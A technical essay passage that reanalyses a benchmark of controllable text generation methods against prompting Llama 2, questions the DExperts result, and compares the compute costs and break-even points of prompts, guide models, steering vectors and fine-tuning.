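| DisCup | GPT-2 Large | 91.5% | not run | 5 GB | 0.50 s |
| GeDi | GPT-2 XL | 91.2% | 84.0% | 9.4 GB | 2.84 s |
| Instruction | Llama 2 70B | 90.7% | 55.6% | 137.9 GB | 1.91 s |
| Instruction with two examples | Llama 2 70B | 82.1% | 51.1% | 137.9 GB | 2.41 s |
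| Instruction | Falcon 40B | 79.8% | 45.9% | 83.6 GB | 1.37 s |
| PPLM | GPT-2 Medium | 73.8% | 72.1% | 1.5 GB | 37.42 s |
| BOLT | GPT-2 Large | 63.6% | not run | 3.7 GB | 22.80 s |
| CAT-PAW | GPT-2 Medium | 61.1% | 62.0% | 3 GB | 14.69 s |
| DExperts | GPT-2 Large | 50.4% | not run | 9.2 GB | 0.19 s |
| CTRL | its own | not run | 40.6% | 14.4 GB | 1.93 s |

The times are for sentiment control, except for CTRL, which ran only on topics. Prior CTG and DisCup train a separate short sequence of vectors for each attribute and put it in front of the input. BOLT learns a number to add to each logit, and must learn these numbers again for every text it writes.

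On sentiment, GeDi's average across the three classifiers was only half a point above that of the Llama 2 instruction. Two classifiers scored GeDi higher, by 95.0% to 90.6% and by 97.6% to 92.3%, while the third scored Llama 2 higher, by 89.3% to 81.0%. The first two were trained on film reviews, as was GeDi's guide, and the third on Yelp reviews, so a shared training domain may have helped GeDi. The third classifier also had a recall of only 73% on a standard set of reviews, meaning it missed more than a quarter of the texts in its target class. It came from the developers of Prior CTG, the system with the highest average. By majority vote, GeDi came first with 97.4%.

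Lorandi and Belz conclude that specialised systems "consistently outperform" general chat models. Their sentiment results don't support the word "consistently", since the Llama 2 instruction beat four of the seven specialised systems. It also did well on fluency, which they measured with a score called SLOR:

$$\text{SLOR}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\big(\ln p_M(S) - \ln p_u(S)\big)$$

Here $p_M(S)$ is the probability a language model assigns to the text $S$, $|S|$ is its length, and $p_u(S)$ is the probability its tokens would have if each occurred independently of its context. Perplexity penalizes a text merely for using rare words, and subtracting $\ln p_u$ avoids this. Llama 2 scored 12.9, compared with 12.0 for Prior CTG, 11.5 for GeDi and 11.4 for DisCup. Some of this advantage must come from the larger base model.

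Specialised systems had their clearest advantage on the keyword task, in which each text had to include four given words, such as "plea", "subpoena", "transcript" and "bankrupt". C BART, a small model built to insert and replace words around fixed keywords, included all four every time, while Llama 2 did so in 27.6% of texts. C BART took 0.05 seconds per text. Its output was considerably less fluent, however, with a SLOR score of 9.7 compared with 13.2 for Llama 2.

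### DExperts and the score of a system with no control

The most surprising result is the 50.4% for DExperts. On the neutral web prompts alone it scored 50.5%. In the original experiment by Liu and colleagues it averaged 95.4%, steering 94.5% of texts to positive and 96.2% to negative.

A system that ignores the requested sentiment always scores 50% on this test. If it writes positive text with probability $q$, it succeeds on a share $q$ of the positive requests and $1-q$ of the negative ones. With equal numbers of both, the average is

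$$\frac{q + (1-q)}{2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

whatever the value of $q$. All three classifiers put DExperts between 50.3% and 50.5%, which is what GPT-2 Large would score without any guides.

Lorandi and Belz point out the drop but don't explain it. They write that they kept the settings from the original papers, but their appendix lists a control strength of $\alpha = 0$ for DExperts, a value at which the formula leaves the base model unchanged. Liu and colleagues used 3.2 for positive and −3.2 for negative text, and the example command published with their code also sets 3.2. The appendix entry could be a mistake, so the cause remains unconfirmed. Until somebody repeats the test with a confirmed setting, the result is not good evidence that DExperts works badly.

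A second system, Multi CTG, scored almost exactly at chance. This earlier method from the developers of Prior CTG had to produce text with one of two sentiments and one of four topics. A system with no control would get the sentiment right 50% of the time, the topic 25% and both 12.5%. Multi CTG scored 50.1%, 24.9% and 12.5%. Lorandi and Belz don't comment on this match, and they leave Multi CTG out of their comparison with the original papers.

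The DExperts result also strongly affects the broader finding that published scores are unreliable. Of the eight scores that could be compared with the original papers, five were lower in the new test. The correlation between old and new scores was 0.31, but leaving out DExperts raises it to about 0.74. Seven pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, but they suggest that the original papers were a better guide than a correlation of 0.31 implies. Large differences remain among the other methods. BOLT's sentiment score fell from 80.1% to 64.9%, while CAT-PAW's topic score rose from 49.1% to 76.5%.

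### Why prompting did so badly on topics

Llama 2's score of 55.6% on topics is hard to interpret because of how the test defined them. All three topic classifiers were trained on AG News, a collection of news stories sorted into world, sports, business, and science and technology, and so was GeDi's guide. Llama 2 was only told to write a text "with a World topic" or one of the other labels. It was not told that "world" means international affairs in AG News, so a text about travel or nature would be a reasonable response. World and business were the weakest topics for most systems, though not for GeDi or Prior CTG. Krause and colleagues had seen the same weakness when they gave GeDi the keyword "world" without training it on that topic.

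The topic scores of PPLM and CAT-PAW aren't comparable with the others because Lorandi and Belz list labels for these two systems only for science and technology, the easiest topic for every system. In Krause and colleagues' test, GPT-2 XL wrote about that topic 68% of the time without any control. The prompts in that test were different, but PPLM's 72.1% may be little better than using no control.

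The examples in the longer prompts also help explain why those prompts lowered Llama 2's scores. For the web prompts, the "positive" example was a sentence about tectonic activity and the cooling of the moon, and the "negative" one gave the size of a test article for a company's sail. Neither sentence expresses an opinion, so a model that imitated them would write neutral text. The lower scores are therefore better evidence about these two examples than about whether examples help in general.

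### Why ConGenBench came out the other way

In ConGenBench, Ashok and Póczos had found that a one-line instruction beat every specialised method on the tasks they compared. The two sets of results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them, because DExperts was the only specialised method in both tests, and prompting beat it each time. GeDi, DisCup and Prior CTG, which scored slightly higher than Llama 2 on sentiment, weren't in ConGenBench, and FUDGE and NeuroLogic weren't in the later test.

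ConGenBench used human judges, while Lorandi and Belz used classifiers, which give higher scores to text that resembles their training data. This matters most for topics, which showed the largest gap in the later test. In ConGenBench, people rated the instruction above every specialised method for continuations about world news.

Ashok and Póczos ran the methods and the instruction on the same models or close variants, so their results mostly reflect the method. Lorandi and Belz compared complete systems as their developers released them, so their results combine the effects of the method, the base model and the training data. Those results can help someone choose a released system, but they don't show whether GeDi would still lead if its guide steered Llama 2.

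Neither comparison shows how these methods would perform on current models. Llama 2 and Falcon date from 2023, and most of the specialised systems in the later test run on GPT-2, which dates from 2019. Better instruction-following would probably improve the results for prompting, but measuring the improvement would require a new test.

### What each method requires

Lorandi and Belz report that prompting used by far the most memory, but their figures mainly reflect the size of the base model. An instruction adds nothing to the 138 GB that Llama 2 70B needs, while GeDi would need those 138 GB plus memory for its guide. The times aren't directly comparable either, because DExperts and DisCup stopped after 20 tokens, while GeDi and the chat models could continue to 100. The chat models also ran on faster graphics cards. Only the slowness of PPLM, CAT-PAW and BOLT is too great for these differences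 to explain. All three repeat an optimization while generating text.

A fairer comparison looks at what each method adds to a model that is already running:

| Method | Labels or scorer | Training | Extra computing per token | Shared vocabulary | Access needed | What a new attribute costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | Codes that come with the text | Whole model, from scratch | None | Not needed | Weights | More training with a new code |
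| PPLM | Word list or labelled text | None or a tiny classifier | Several forward and backward passes | Not needed | Weights and internals | A word list or classifier |
| GeDi | Text in two classes | One guide | Two guide passes | Needed | Token probabilities | A new guide, or one keyword for a topic |
| DExperts | Text with and without the attribute | Two guides | Two guide passes | Needed | Token probabilities | Two new guides |
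| Quark | Scorer | Whole model | None | Not needed | Weights | A new training run |
| SteerLM | Responses with ratings | Whole model and a rating model | None | Not needed | Weights | New ratings and a new run |
| Self-debiasing | None | None | One full pass per attribute | Automatic | Token probabilities | One sentence |
| PREADD, classifier-free guidance | None | None | One full pass | Automatic | Token probabilities | One sentence |
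| Proxy-tuning | Data for tuning the expert | One guide, or none if it is public | Two guide passes | Needed, unless converted to bytes | Token probabilities | A small tuned model |
| RAD | Text with graded labels | One small reward model | One guide step per candidate | Not needed, but helps | Probabilities of the top tokens | A new reward model |
| GenARM | Pairs of responses | One guide | One guide pass | Needed | Token probabilities | A new guide |
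| Steering vector | Contrasting texts | None, or a short run | Almost none | Not needed | Internal activations | A new vector and a search for its strength |
| Instruction | None | None by the user | Only the tokens of the instruction | Not needed | Text only | One sentence |
| Sampling with a checker | Checker | None, or a scorer | One full response per extra attempt | Not needed | Text only | A new checker |

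"Token probabilities" means the probabilities of as many candidates as possible, not just the short lists that commercial services return.

Methods that need more computation before generating any text generally need less during generation. Quark and SteerLM do all their extra computation in training and add none during generation. A second prompt requires no training but doubles the computation for every token. Guides are between these two, requiring some training and adding some computation per token. Steering vectors are the exception because they need little computation at either stage. However, simple vectors give weaker control than a good prompt when the text is equally coherent.

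### Break-even points for a 70-billion-parameter model

Which of these computing requirements matters depends on how much text someone plans to generate. The comparison below counts arithmetic operations, using a common approximation. A model performs about 2 operations per parameter to process one token, a multiplication and an addition. Training on one token takes about 6 per parameter, because working backward through the network to adjust the weights takes roughly twice as many operations as the forward pass.

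A 70-billion-parameter model thus uses $2 \times 70 \times 10^9 = 1.4 \times 10^{11}$ operations to generate one token. Suppose that an operator wants to control one attribute and can choose between three methods:

- **A second prompt.** This needs no preparation. Every token requires another pass through the base model, which adds $1.4 \times 10^{11}$ operations, or 100%.
- **Two guides with 7 billion parameters each.** Training both on 50 million tokens takes $2 \times 6 \times 7 \times 10^9 \times 50 \times 10^6 = 4.2 \times 10^{18}$ operations. Running both adds $2.8 \times 10^{10}$ operations per token, or 20%.
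- **Tuning the whole model as Quark does.** For each of 50 million tokens, sampling takes 2 operations per parameter, the pass through the original model for the KL penalty takes 2, and training takes 6. This makes $10 \times 70 \times 10^9 \times 50 \times 10^6 = 3.5 \times 10^{19}$ operations, and nothing afterwards.

If preparation takes $F$ operations and each generated token takes $c$ extra operations, the total for $N$ tokens is $F + cN$. Two methods break even where their totals are equal:

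$$N = \frac{F_2 - F_1}{c_1 - c_2}$$

For the second prompt and the guides, this gives $4.2 \times 10^{18} / (1.4 \times 10^{11} - 2.8 \times 10^{10})$, or about 38 million tokens. Tuning becomes cheaper than the second prompt after 250 million tokens and cheaper than the guides after about 1.1 billion. The totals at four volumes, in units of $10^{18}$ operations, are as follows:

| Tokens generated | Second prompt | Two guides | Tuning |
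|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | **1.4** | 4.5 | 35 |
| 100 million | 14 | **7** | 35 |
| 1 billion | 140 | **32** | 35 |
| 10 billion | 1,400 | 284 | **35** |

With responses of 300 tokens, the guides overtake the second prompt after 125,000 responses, and tuning overtakes the guides after about 3.7 million.

The choice of 50 million training tokens is arbitrary, but the break-even points are proportional to it. If training uses $T$ tokens, they are at $0.75T$, $5T$ and $22T$. Fifty million is realistic for Quark. Lu and colleagues sampled continuations for 85,000 prompts 16 times, which comes to 27 million tokens at 20 tokens per continuation. The estimate assumes that tuning uses every sampled token once, but Quark keeps its samples and can train on them repeatedly, which would take more computation.

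Guides can need far fewer training tokens. Liu and colleagues matched GeDi's level of toxicity after training each guide on 40,960 tokens. With that little training, two 7-billion-parameter guides would use less total arithmetic than a second prompt after only about 31,000 generated tokens, or roughly a hundred responses. Smaller guides also compare better with tuning. Two 1-billion-parameter guides trained on 50 million tokens add about 3% to the arithmetic per token, so tuning would use less in total only after 8.6 billion generated tokens. If a suitable tuned and untuned pair is already public, as in proxy-tuning, the guides need no training and use less arithmetic than a second prompt from the first token.

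An ordinary instruction usually uses less arithmetic than any of the three. A service can process a fixed instruction once, store the resulting internal vectors and reuse them for every request. Otherwise, a long instruction before a short reply can use more arithmetic than the guides. Processing 93 tokens, the average prompt length in one test on AxBench concepts, takes about 31% of the arithmetic needed to generate 300 tokens. The break-even points therefore matter mainly when an instruction alone doesn't control the text well enough.

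### What the operation count leaves out

*Labels* can take far more time to produce than the guides take to train. An A100 graphics card that sustains 40% of its rated maximum performs about $1.25 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, so it could train both guides in around 9 hours. The comments in Liu and colleagues' small dataset averaged 63 tokens, and at that length 50 million tokens is about 800,000 comments. At 20 seconds per comment, a person would need more than 4,400 hours to label enough for a single guide. Labelling would take far less time if 650 examples were enough, and no new labelling is needed if the labels already exist, as they did for toxicity.

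*Calls to a scorer* add to the time and computation Quark needs. Its toxicity run needed scores for about 1.4 million texts. Outside services limit how fast a program can send requests, and the scripts Liu and colleagues published for scoring text with Perspective include a setting for that limit. Scoring 1.4 million texts would take 16 days at one request per second, or 15 hours at 25 per second. A developer with their own 7-billion-parameter scorer would avoid the wait and add only about 2% to the operations for tuning.

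*Memory* determines whether a method can be used. At two bytes per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter model takes 140 GB and the two 7-billion-parameter guides take another 28 GB. Training takes much more, because the program also stores gradients and running averages for every parameter. A common setup needs 16 bytes per parameter, or about 110 GB for each guide and 1,100 GB for the large model. One machine with several graphics cards can train the guides, while fully tuning the large model needs a cluster or techniques that reduce memory use.

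*Batching* means processing several texts at once, and it can change which method is fastest. For each new token, the program must read all the model's weights from memory. If two A100 cards share the 140 GB, reading takes about 35 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for a single text takes less than one. With only one user, the program can run both prompts together and read the weights once, so the second prompt adds almost no time. Guides have their own weights to read, so they can slow generation by more than their share of the arithmetic, as they did in proxy-tuning. On a busy server that processes hundreds of texts together, arithmetic takes most of the time, and the operation counts become a better estimate.

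### A developer with the weights and many users

A company that trains and hosts its own model can use every method in the table. Tuning is usually the best choice for a property that every response should have, such as avoiding abuse. It adds no computation during generation, and a large service quickly generates the billion tokens needed to make up for the computation used in tuning. Tuning also leaves no separate guide or second prompt to maintain.

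The break-even points apply to each attribute separately, so the total number of tokens is misleading when attributes differ between users. A service that generates a billion tokens spread evenly over a thousand attributes produces only a million for each, too few to make up for the compute used to train either a pair of guides or a tuned model on 50 million tokens. General instruction tuning avoids this problem by covering many attributes at once.

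Guides and steering vectors also take less memory than fully tuned copies. Five fully tuned copies of a 70-billion-parameter model, one per attribute, take 700 GB. One base model with five pairs of 7-billion-parameter guides takes 280 GB. A steering vector for one layer of Llama 2 70B has 8,192 numbers and takes about 16 kilobytes, so the company could store thousands of them.

### A researcher with open weights

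A researcher who downloads an open model has the same access as the company but usually generates much less text. The standard toxicity test on 10,000 prompts, for example, requires generating at most 5 million tokens, far below the first break-even point of 38 million. At that volume, a second prompt would use about a sixth of the arithmetic needed to train and run the guides, and a steering vector would use even less.

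The main reason to train guides is then better control, not less computing, because a second prompt can't bring out an attribute that the model doesn't recognize. For example, a researcher studying a community's own definition of harassment may have to train guides on examples, and can then test those guides on several models from the same family without retraining them. Full tuning makes sense if the researcher is studying the tuned model itself or if other people will use it heavily.

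### A customer who receives only text

A customer of a commercial service that returns only text can still combine an instruction with repeated sampling, which need not be expensive if the instruction usually works. A program can check each response and stop at the first that passes. If each attempt passes independently with probability $p$, it needs $1/p$ attempts on average, so the extra cost compared with a single response is

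$$\frac{1}{p} - 1$$

Retrying an instruction until it works adds an average of 11% to the computation if it works 90% of the time, not counting the checker. The increase is 20%, the same as running the two guides, if it works five times in six, and 100%, the same as a second prompt, if it works half the time. The average success rate with three formal constraints in ComplexIF is 12.5%, which implies an increase of 700%, and probably more in practice because failures tend to repeat. Rewording the instruction may then help more than further attempts.
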